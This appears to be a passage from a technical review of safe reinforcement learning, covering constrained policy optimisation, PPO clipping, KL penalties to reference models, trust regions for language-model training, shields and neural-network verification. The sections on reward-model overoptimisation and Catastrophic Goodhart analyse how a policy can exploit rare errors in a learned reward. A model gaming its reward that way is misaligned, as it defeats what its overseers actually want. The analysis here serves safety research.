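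Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to allow for approximation errors. A second network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, usually 5 or 20. CPO adds this probability to the cost, so the agent incurs cost before it reaches an unsafe state.

The CPO experiments used a simulated point mass, four-legged robot and simple humanoid. In one task, the agents earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrower safe area. In another, they collected apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb they touched. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in the circle task and 0.1 or 0.2 in the gathering task. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits. CPO approximately respected them in all five experiments, and with the point mass the cost settled almost exactly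 at the limit. Even without the safety margin, CPO came close to satisfying the constraint.

These experiments used κ = 0.01 and a discount of 0.995. The permitted excess is then about 5,600 if $\bar A_C$ is 1, but even a robot that was unsafe at every step would have a total discounted cost of at most 200. The evidence that CPO respects its limits therefore comes entirely from the experiments. The curves average five or ten runs, so some individual runs may have exceeded the limits. A limit of 10 also permits a fair amount of unsafe behaviour in every episode.

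### Bounds that a designer can check

Better value estimates are one way to make an improvement guarantee usable. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that an algorithm needs estimates only in the states the agent visits, and that running enough simulated episodes from each of those states makes the estimates as accurate as necessary. This can take many episodes. On the grid, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 to bound the value of one action from below with a margin of 0.1 on the scale of 10. The simulator must also be able to start from any state the agent visits.

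Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, avoid values and advantages altogether. They start with a base policy that is already fairly safe and limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action. If

$$\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}\le\beta$$

for every action in every state, then no sequence of T actions and the states they lead to can become more than β^T times as likely. The same is true of every sequence that ends in an accident, so

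$$P(\text{accident under }\pi')\;\le\;\beta^T\,P(\text{accident under }\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The environment's transition probabilities cancel, as they do in importance sampling, and β^T is the largest importance weight an episode can have.

The base policy's risk can be bounded by running test episodes. If n episodes pass without an accident, the probability of an accident in an episode is at most p with confidence 1−(1−p)ⁿ. On the grid, 299 ten-step episodes without a fall limit the base policy's risk to 1% with 95% confidence. If the designer will accept a 5% risk for the new policy, β can be 5^(1/10), or about 1.17. An action that the base policy takes 10% of the time may then rise to 11.7%. The agent could follow the edge route every time only if the base policy already took each edge action at least 85% of the time.

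A ratio limit protects against rare disasters better than a KL limit does. If the current policy takes a fatal action 1% of the time, a KL limit of 0.01 in that state allows the action's probability to triple, because the action contributes little to the divergence. A ratio limit of β = 1.17 allows the probability to rise only to 1.17%.

To enforce the limit, Cloete and colleagues compare the new policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state the agent enters, and replace the new policy's probabilities with the closest permitted ones. They do this for policies that choose continuous actions from normal distributions, where finding the replacement takes a few milliseconds. Unlike an average KL limit, this limit holds even in states that no training batch contained. They can also train the new policy under the limit, using a modified version of Proximal Policy Optimization,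 so that it learns to perform well after the correction.

Cloete and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. Using about 10,000 episodes, they bounded the base policy's risk at 0.9%, with a one in 10 million chance that the bound fails. They kept episodes to at most 21 steps by having the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual. With β = 1.12, the bound on the new policy's risk is about 10%, and the robot reached the goal 2% faster. With β = 1.25, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

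The robot was much safer than the bound suggests. Cloete and colleagues ran each new policy for 1,000 episodes, and the upper limits they calculated from the results stayed near 2.5% up to β = 1.25. For policies trained under the restriction, the limit was still about 2.5% at β = 100, where the robot was 14% faster than the base policy. So most of the speed-up came at settings where the only evidence of safety came from testing the finished policy.

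The bound quickly becomes useless as episodes get longer. If the risk is allowed to rise from 0.9% to 10%, β can be at most 1.12 over 21 steps, but only 1.024 over 100 steps. The base policy must also be stochastic, because an action with probability zero stays at zero for any β.

For short episodes, a ratio limit also greatly reduces the amount of logged data needed to test an update. With β = 1.17 and ten steps, no importance weight exceeds 5. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 3,750 episodes from the base policy to bound the new policy's rescaled return with a margin of 0.1. With the behaviour policy that took the edge action half the time, the same margin required 157 million episodes.

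## Penalties, clipping and reference models without a bound

Most large-scale reinforcement learning uses a mechanism from a theorem under conditions the theorem doesn't cover. Common forms of this heuristic safety include penalising harm, ignoring samples whose action probabilities have changed too much, and penalising departures from a reference model.

### A price that adjusts itself

CPO solves a constrained problem at every update. A Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. If $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\ell$ the limit on cost, the agent maximises

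$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\ell\big),$$

and after each update the program changes the price λ according to the measured cost $\hat J_C$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-\ell)\}.$$

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The step size η sets how fast.

By a standard duality theorem, if the agent finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier λ, and the step size η is small, the average cost over a long run ends up near or below the limit, and the average return ends up near the best that the limit allows. The theorem doesn't bound the cost of any single policy. In practice, even the result about averages doesn't apply, because a neural network that takes a few gradient steps between updates to λ doesn't find the best policy for each value.

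Suppose the agent may fall in at most 5% of attempts on the grid, and λ is the penalty per fall. The edge policy is worth 0.70 more than the cautious one before penalties and falls in 5.9% of attempts, so it is the better choice until λ reaches 0.70/0.059, or about 11.9. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, λ rises by only 0.0088 per update, so the agent breaks the limit for about 1,350 updates. It then switches to the cautious policy, λ drops by 0.05, and the edge policy soon becomes the better choice again. From then on the agent uses the edge policy in about 17 of every 20 updates. It falls in 5% of attempts on average, as the theorem predicts, but each policy it uses either breaks the limit or never falls. With η = 100 the first phase lasts only 14 updates, but estimation errors then cause much larger swings in λ.

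Joshua Achiam, who proved CPO's bound, later compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark he created with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei. In it, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO kept to the cost limit fairly reliably, but CPO, despite its worst-case bound, exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments because of approximation errors. Safety Gym also records the average cost over all of training, since most of the harm can occur before the final policy meets the limit. Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor, adds tasks with several agents and tasks with camera input.

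### What PPO clips

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, replaces TRPO's constrained optimisation with ordinary gradient steps. Let r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) be the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and Â its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average over sampled actions of

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where clip(·) moves r to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. The usual clip width c is 0.2. If a good action had probability 10%, its sample stops contributing to the gradient once the probability passes 12%. If the probability has dropped to 5% by mistake, the minimum keeps the sample active so that training can correct the error.

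PPO's clipping rule resembles the TRPO theorem because the total variation between two policies in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions. If every ratio in every state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation would be at most 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and A_max = 1, the theorem would then limit the surrogate's error to 3.6. That guarantee is already weak on a scale of 10, and PPO doesn't keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

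*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why clipping does not keep the ratio within its range. Once a ratio leaves the range, its sample has no gradient, so nothing pulls the ratio back. The other samples still change the network's shared parameters, which can push the ratio further out. The paper proves that a small step does this whenever the total gradient points the same way as that sample's gradient would have without clipping. In a count over a million samples, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

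The second reason is that PPO computes the probability ratio only for the action the agent took. Suppose an agent goes up half the time, left a quarter of the time and right a quarter of the time. If the sampled action is "up", an update can leave its probability at 50% and move all of the probability of "left" to "right". The sampled ratio is then 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new is infinite. Cloete and colleagues' ratio limit avoids this because it covers every action.

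Wang and colleagues measured the size of real updates by training PPO on six simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios ended an update outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2, and the largest ratio exceeded 4 on all six. Still, when they widened the clip to 0.6 or removed it, ratios and divergences grew much larger, and learning failed on every task. The implementation tricks that an earlier study had credited with most of PPO's performance are therefore not enough without the clip.

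Their method, Truly PPO, clips according to the KL divergence and adds a penalty that pulls the policy back once it goes too far. On a simulated two-legged walker, it reached a target score in 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. They prove that a version of the method never reduces the return. The proof requires the largest KL divergence over all states and a penalty coefficient as large as the TRPO theorem's, but the experiments used sampled states and a coefficient of only 5.

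The heuristics are fast and don't require a model of the environment. In the same comparison, PPO variants trained for a million steps in 24 minutes, while SAC and TD3, two leading algorithms of the time that reuse old data, took 182 and 238 minutes. On the most complex task, a humanoid with 17 controls, PPO's average reward was 6,621 and TRPO's was 4,254. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRPO's second-order approximations become inaccurate when there are many controls.

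### Distance from the last policy and from the first

TRPO and PPO limit how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the latest data, which is replaced after every update. A reference model stays fixed, so a penalty on divergence from it limits the policy's total drift over training. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

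A small limit on each update doesn't keep the total drift small. Suppose the original policy takes some action once in a million times, and every update keeps the KL divergence of the old policy from the new below 0.01, TRPO's usual limit. The first update can raise the action's probability to about 1%, the second to 3%, and the eleventh to more than 50%. This can happen even if the limit applies to the maximum divergence over states.

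With a reference policy π₀ and a learned reward U, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

For a language model's complete responses y, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\lambda}.$$

A program may hold λ fixed or adjust it to keep the divergence near a target. The penalty looks like the one in the TRPO theorem, but that theorem compares two policies under the same reward and assumes the reward is correct. In training from human feedback, U is a model fitted to people's judgements and is always somewhat wrong, so a bound on the change in U does not limit the loss in what people actually want.

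### One in a million

A KL limit does bound how often the new policy can do something the reference rarely does. Let q be the event's probability under the reference and p its probability under the new policy. Grouping all responses into those with the event and those without can only reduce the divergence, so

$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

For q equal to one in a million, these are the highest probabilities that a limit permits. The last column uses the divergence in the other direction, the one in which TRPO measures an update:

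| Limit in nats | New policy from reference | Reference from new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99.99% |

For a language model, the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a word or word fragment). An average of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. With that much divergence, a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model can appear in almost one conversation in ten.

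The reward determines whether training uses this allowance. Under the formula for π*, earning Δ more reward than everything else multiplies an event's odds by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With λ = 0.1, a bonus of 1.4 raises odds of one in a million to about even. If the reward model gives the event no bonus, the penalty keeps it rare.

The reference may also only approximate a person the designer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers a Bayesian imitator, a model that averages over many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator assigns 0.1% probability to a hypothesis under which they take it 0.1% of the time. The imitator assigns the action a probability of one in a million, so the table applies. A KL penalty towards the person's true policy would be infinite for any policy that might take the action.

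*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) instead proposes a pessimistic imitator, which caps each action's probability at the lowest value that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the imitator is cautious enough, a KL penalty towards it is provably at least as strong as one towards the person being imitated. The method requires continued human oversight, and sometimes no policy close to the imitator is useful.

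### Optimising the wrong reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when training pushes an imperfect reward too far. Its experiments optimise a proxy reward model and score the results with a separate "gold" model that plays the part of the true objective. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the gold score first rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

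$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},$$

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the starting score when d is e times larger. That corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times the one at the peak.

A KL penalty did not change the best gold score available at a given divergence. It stopped the policy from drifting further, which had the same effect as ending training early. At the same gold score, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the proxy overstated their quality more. The later experiments therefore set the penalty to zero. The paper warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and it doesn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

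Methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve above to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

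*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a small enough KL divergence from the reference policy prevents a new policy from exploiting reward errors depends on the reward model's rarest errors. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy can produce an error of 10,000 once in every 1,000 responses and otherwise copy the reference. Its average reward rises by about 10, and its KL divergence is only 0.01 nats. Producing an error of a million once in every 100,000 responses gives the same average gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In both cases, the average true value hardly changes despite the higher reward.

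This works because the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If errors above t occurred with probability $e^{-t}$, the first of those policies would need a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected true value grow without bound.

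Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences in one test and 16,000 sequences written by a language model in another. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs also found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best input found in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The tests measured the reward itself, so they are indirect evidence about the error. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors depend on the true value, in which case their positive theorem would not apply, because it assumes independence. They point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

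The main argument for the penalty is that a language model trained only to maximise reward collapses towards a few high-scoring responses, as Korbak and Perez (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. With the penalty, the best policy is π* above, which has the form of a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and a larger λ gives that evidence less weight. This explains why the penalty preserves variety, but the quality of the posterior still depends on the quality of the reward.

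*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the more practical argument that designers should use some form of KL regularisation, but that it hardly matters whether they choose an explicit penalty, early stopping or PPO's limit on each update. The 2022 experiments support this for average quality but don't settle how each form affects rare events, because an average gold score can hide a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the penalty only opposes a collapse that the objective causes, so designers have to tune it carefully. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which reduces rewards for common outcomes relative to rare ones, so that the penalty only has to control the distance from the reference.

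### Trust regions for language models

A language model's state is the text so far and its action is the next token. Episodes can last thousands of steps without discounting (γ = 1), which makes the factor 1/(1−γ) in the TRPO theorem infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a replacement for responses of at most T tokens. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the total variation is at most v at every token, the gain is at least the surrogate's prediction minus 2T(T−1)v². For 1,000 tokens, this penalty is below 1 only if v is below about 0.0007.

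*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the surrogate's error for a response of 4,096 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, the classical bound is 1,677. The paper's best new bound, which uses further assumptions about the total divergence, is 4.1. The new bound guarantees progress only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, but two policies' average rewards can differ by at most 1.

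In these systems, unlike in the grid, the program that writes the responses and the program that computes the gradients assign different probabilities to the same token because of small numerical differences, even when they use the same parameters. In models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding error can change which subnetworks are used. Li and colleagues describe cases where a token has probability 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. The policy can therefore be outside the trust region before any update.

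Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, drops a whole response from the gradient if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Their main theorem assumes that the divergence stays within the threshold in every context the model can reach, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't apply if the mask removes any response. A second theorem drops this assumption but subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. If 30% of responses are rejected, it subtracts at least 0.3 on a reward scale of 1.

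In experiments on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, while PPO's clip made it less stable than using no clip. In the robot tasks, by contrast, removing the clip was disastrous. The mismatch between the two programs may explain the difference. One threshold that worked was 0.05, 500 times the value in the calculation above, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

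Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure of policy change when the vocabulary is large. PPO clips an update that raises a token from 0.01% to 1% because the ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. It allows a drop from 99% to 80%, where the ratio is 0.81, although 19% has moved. Their method, DPPO, blocks updates based on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, or on a KL divergence computed from that probability. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

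For their stability test, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should reach nearly 100%. DPPO did, while methods without a trust region collapsed. Methods that measured change from recomputed probabilities, instead of the probabilities that had generated the data, also collapsed. To find the cause, they took an unstable method and blocked only updates that penalised a token and had lowered its probability by at least 0.5. This prevented collapse, although such updates were at most 0.5% of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent it. In five larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, a PPO variant that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

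DPPO improves learning partly by letting rare tokens become common faster. This can be a disadvantage for safety, because a limit on ratios is what restrains rare disasters. An action whose probability rises from one in a million to 1% has a ratio of 10,000 but moves only 0.01 of the probability. DPPO also shares PPO's other weakness. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO's mask acts only after the policy has left the trust region, and only on samples that would push it further out, so the mask does not bring the policy back.

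Later work varies the divergence measure and the width of the clip. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the TRPO theorem to a family of divergences and presents PPO and DPPO as special cases. Its best version uses the KL divergence and weights each token's contribution by its probability under the old policy. This version scored 50% higher on mathematics and 14% higher on coding than the standard clip. The theorem limits the largest divergence over all states, but the algorithm clips an estimate from a single sampled token.

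*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of a correct answer change more when few other attempts at the same problem succeeded. In one setting with eight attempts per problem, the upper clip width shrinks from 0.28 when one attempt succeeds to 0.2 when all eight do. The paper starts from the guarantee for the worst-case divergence, then replaces the worst case with an average over the batch to make the problem tractable, as TRPO did in 2015.

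### Testing in place of a theorem

Developers who train frontier models this way have to justify a run by other means, so they test the model before, during and after training. Some assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include the divergence from the reference model as a warning sign, but the table above shows that even a divergence of 1 nat rules out little. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer needs about 3 million independent responses without a failure, drawn from the same kinds of prompts that users will send. The result applies to the model that produced those responses and may not hold after the next update.

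## Synthesis and verification on a given model

A proof can rule out a failure that testing can only show to be rare, but it requires a model of the environment and a formal specification of what the agent may do. Synthesis uses both to build a policy, or a component that restricts one, so that the specification holds by construction. Verification means trying to prove that an existing policy, such as a trained neural network, meets the specification.

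### Rules in temporal logic

Designers often write specifications in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". On the grid, the rule against falling off the cliff is G ¬cliff, and a rule that the agent must reach the goal is F goal.

G ¬cliff is a safety property, which means that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the agent does later can undo it. F goal is not a safety property, because an agent that has wandered for a thousand steps may still reach the goal on the next one. "Reach the goal within ten steps" is a safety property, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal by the tenth step has violated it. An agent that pushes against the wall forever satisfies G ¬cliff, so the incentive to do something useful has to come from the reward.

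The states a rule covers can include other agents. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) forbid two robots in the same corridors from occupying the same tile, so the rule is about pairs of positions.

Rules can also depend on history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A program can translate such a rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and tracks the information needed to check the rule, here how recently the valve changed.

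### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues synthesise a shield from a specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. The abstraction has to include everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the agent's actions, and an opponent chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can obey the specification forever, whatever the opponent does. On the grid, the algorithm finds it as follows:

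1. Start with the 22 cells outside the cliff.
2. Remove every cell in which each of the four actions might lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more cells drop out.

The first round removes the three slippery cells, because any move from them might end in the cliff. In the cell above the start, moving right now leads outside the set, but the agent can still go up, bump into the wall or return to the start, so that cell stays. The three cells above the slippery ones lose only the move down. No other cells are removed, so the winning region is the 19-cell safe region from the discussion of exploration.

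The shield permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. It blocks six of the region's 76 state-action pairs: moving right at the start and in the cell above it, moving down in the three cells above the slippery ones, and moving left in the cell above the goal.

In the water tank, the same calculation covers several seconds. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which 3 litres may drain away, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

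Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. But the abstraction contains no probabilities, so a 2% risk of death counts the same as certain death, and the shield blocks the edge route.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with a policy that was trained without a shield. The agent can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

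When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalize the agent for the original action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the shield on the grid replaces "right" at the start with "up", an agent that gets the replacement's reward will learn that moving right is as good as moving up, and it may walk into the cliff as soon as someone removes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training under either scheme.

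*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training. But in most experiments, once the shield was removed, their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one, even when the shielded agents had been penalized for blocked actions.

A shielded environment is an MDP with fewer actions. Learning guarantees therefore still hold, relative to the best policy the shield permits, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for replacing actions doesn't change over time. R-MAX would still have an enormous bound on its bad steps, but the shield would prevent the agent from falling on any of them.

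In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents never broke the specification. On a 9-by-9 grid with bombs and a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only unshielded agents received negative rewards. A simulated car without a shield still crashed at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most tasks, partly because they could update their estimates for several ranked actions at once. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. It used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, while the agent learned from screen images.

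Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state. This agrees with the earlier argument about two grids that look alike until the agent moves right.

### Spending a budget of risk

Probabilistic shields use the transition probabilities to allow some risk. For each action, the shield of Könighofer and colleagues computes the lowest probability of a violation within the next k steps that the agent can achieve after taking that action. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds the lowest for any action in that state by more than a threshold, so it always allows at least one action.

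Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. With a threshold of 0.03 on the grid, the shield permits every step of the edge route because each adds a risk of at most 0.02, but the whole route has a risk of 0.059.

A shield with a short horizon can also detect a danger too late to avoid it. Suppose a robot can change its speed by one cell per step, and it is moving at five cells per step towards a cliff nine cells ahead. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves four cells, then three, then two, and falls on the third move. A shield that looks two steps ahead detects no danger, although the fall is already inevitable. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

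Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total probability of a violation. They observe that the earlier probabilistic shields had no formal guarantee of safety and could be unsafe in practice. Their method assumes that the designer knows the safety dynamics, meaning every transition probability that affects whether the agent becomes unsafe. It first computes β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. On the grid, β is 0 in the 19 safe cells, 0.02 in the slippery ones and 1 in the cliff.

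The agent then receives a risk budget that starts at the limit p. With each move, it chooses a budget for each state the move could lead to. The shield ensures that the average of these new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, does not exceed the current budget, and that the budget in each state s is at least β(s). By induction, the probability of a violation is then at most p.

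If p is 0.05, the agent in the cell above the start can go right with probability 0.85 and a budget of 0.0588, and otherwise go up with a budget of 0. The average budget is 0.05, as required. The first move along the edge has a 2% chance of ending in the cliff, where the budget must be 1, which leaves (0.0588 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.0396 for the next cell. The second move leaves 0.02, and the third leaves 0. This is the same 85% mixture that was optimal under a limit on expected cost. An agent that always tried to take the edge would have only 0.0108 left for the third slippery cell, where β is 0.02, so the shield would force it off the edge before then.

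Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches β from below, so stopping early understates the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound on β, and build the shield from that bound.

The theorem covers every policy the agent follows during training as well as the final one. Accidents can still happen during training, as with the p-safe policies of Mazumdar and colleagues. PPO with this shield stayed safe throughout training in environments with between 81 states and just over 100,000, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. It also obtained more reward than CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO, which seemed to learn the constraint but didn't optimise the reward in every environment. The largest environment was a version of Pacman, for which the safety model left out the coins. The shield slowed learning considerably on a task where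 the agent had to find a bridge across lava.

### Braking in time

Model predictive shielding replaces the winning region with a backup policy that the designer trusts. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the agent from there to a safe resting point within a fixed number of steps. Before each action, a simulation checks whether the next state would be recoverable. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

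The backup policy for the robot heading for the cliff is to brake. At a speed of five, the robot needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 free cells to stop. If it accelerates to six, it moves six cells and then needs another 15, so the shield permits acceleration only when at least 21 cells ahead are free. An agent that starts in a recoverable state remains in one, because it either moves to another recoverable state or follows the backup policy, which keeps it recoverable. The simulation covers only the current situation, so nobody has to list the states in advance.

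The backup policy may be safe but keep the agent from making progress. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe agents that come too close to the wall while trying to pass through a rotating gate, so the backup policy repeatedly pushes them back outside. Their method searches a few steps ahead for a recoverable path that also makes progress, and uses the backup policy only if the search fails. They prove that the reward lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the search gets deeper.

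On 13 simulated tasks, Banerjee and colleagues' method needed 76% fewer interventions than ordinary model predictive shielding. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, CPO averaged between 1.7 and 12.1 safety violations per episode, and neither it nor the Lagrangian version of PPO earned a positive return in any of them. The method's guarantee requires a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, which Banerjee and colleagues list as a limitation, though others have extended ordinary model predictive shielding to random environments.

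### Checking a trained network

The first step in verifying a neural policy is to specify what counts as a failure, such as turning left when the sensors show an obstacle on the left. A verifier then either finds an input that causes this failure or proves that none exists. This problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the known algorithms take time exponential in the size of the network.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) show that testing can miss unsafe behavior. They trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but for each one, a verifier found inputs that would make it steer into a wall. Zero collisions in 100 trials only establishes, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below 3%. But a dangerous input matters only if the agent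 can encounter it, and checking inputs alone doesn't establish that.

Many verifiers compute with intervals to cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose two neurons both output x, the network subtracts one from the other, and x lies between 0 and 1. The true result is always 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't record that the neurons are equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. This range is an over-approximation, which means it contains every possible result and some impossible ones. Splitting the input into two halves narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5. Verifiers split repeatedly until the ranges are narrow enough to determine whether the property being checked holds.

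A policy acts many times, so its errors can accumulate. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability that a neural controller fails within a given number of steps. Their controllers balance a pole, either on a pivot or on a moving cart, and have a fault that makes them execute an action twice with probability 0.2. The physics is known and deterministic. The method, called MOSAIC, works as follows:

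1. Divide the possible starting states into boxes, each with an interval for every variable.
2. Split each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each part.
3. Use interval arithmetic to calculate where each part could be after the action, both with and without the fault.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes until the time limit.
5. Treat the boxes as the states of an MDP in which an adversary chooses the part of the box the system is in, and compute the highest probability of failure.
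6. Split the starting boxes whose bound is too high, and recalculate.

The result is an upper bound for every starting state in a box. A bound of 0 proves that the controller can't fail within the time limit. A high bound may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the boxes are too coarse.

Bacci and Parker proved that some starting regions have no risk of failure within seven steps, though training episodes could last 1,000 steps. Longer periods are difficult to verify because the boxes spread and split, and because each step doubles the number of possible fault patterns, from 128 after seven steps to about a million after 20.

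Verification can find flaws in a policy but doesn't repair them. A shield does this by changing unsafe actions as the agent runs. Corsi and colleagues found that running a shield at every step slowed their agents by a factor of 31 to 40, although it changed at most 11% of the actions. Their method therefore verifies as much of the input space as possible in advance and runs the shield only in the rest. A fast sampling method first estimates which regions are safe, and a complete verifier then checks those estimates, so sampling errors can't weaken the guarantee.

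### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state whose values prove that a policy is safe. A barrier certificate for a random environment must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must have an expected value that never rises from one step to the next under the policy. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the certificate's value in the starting state.

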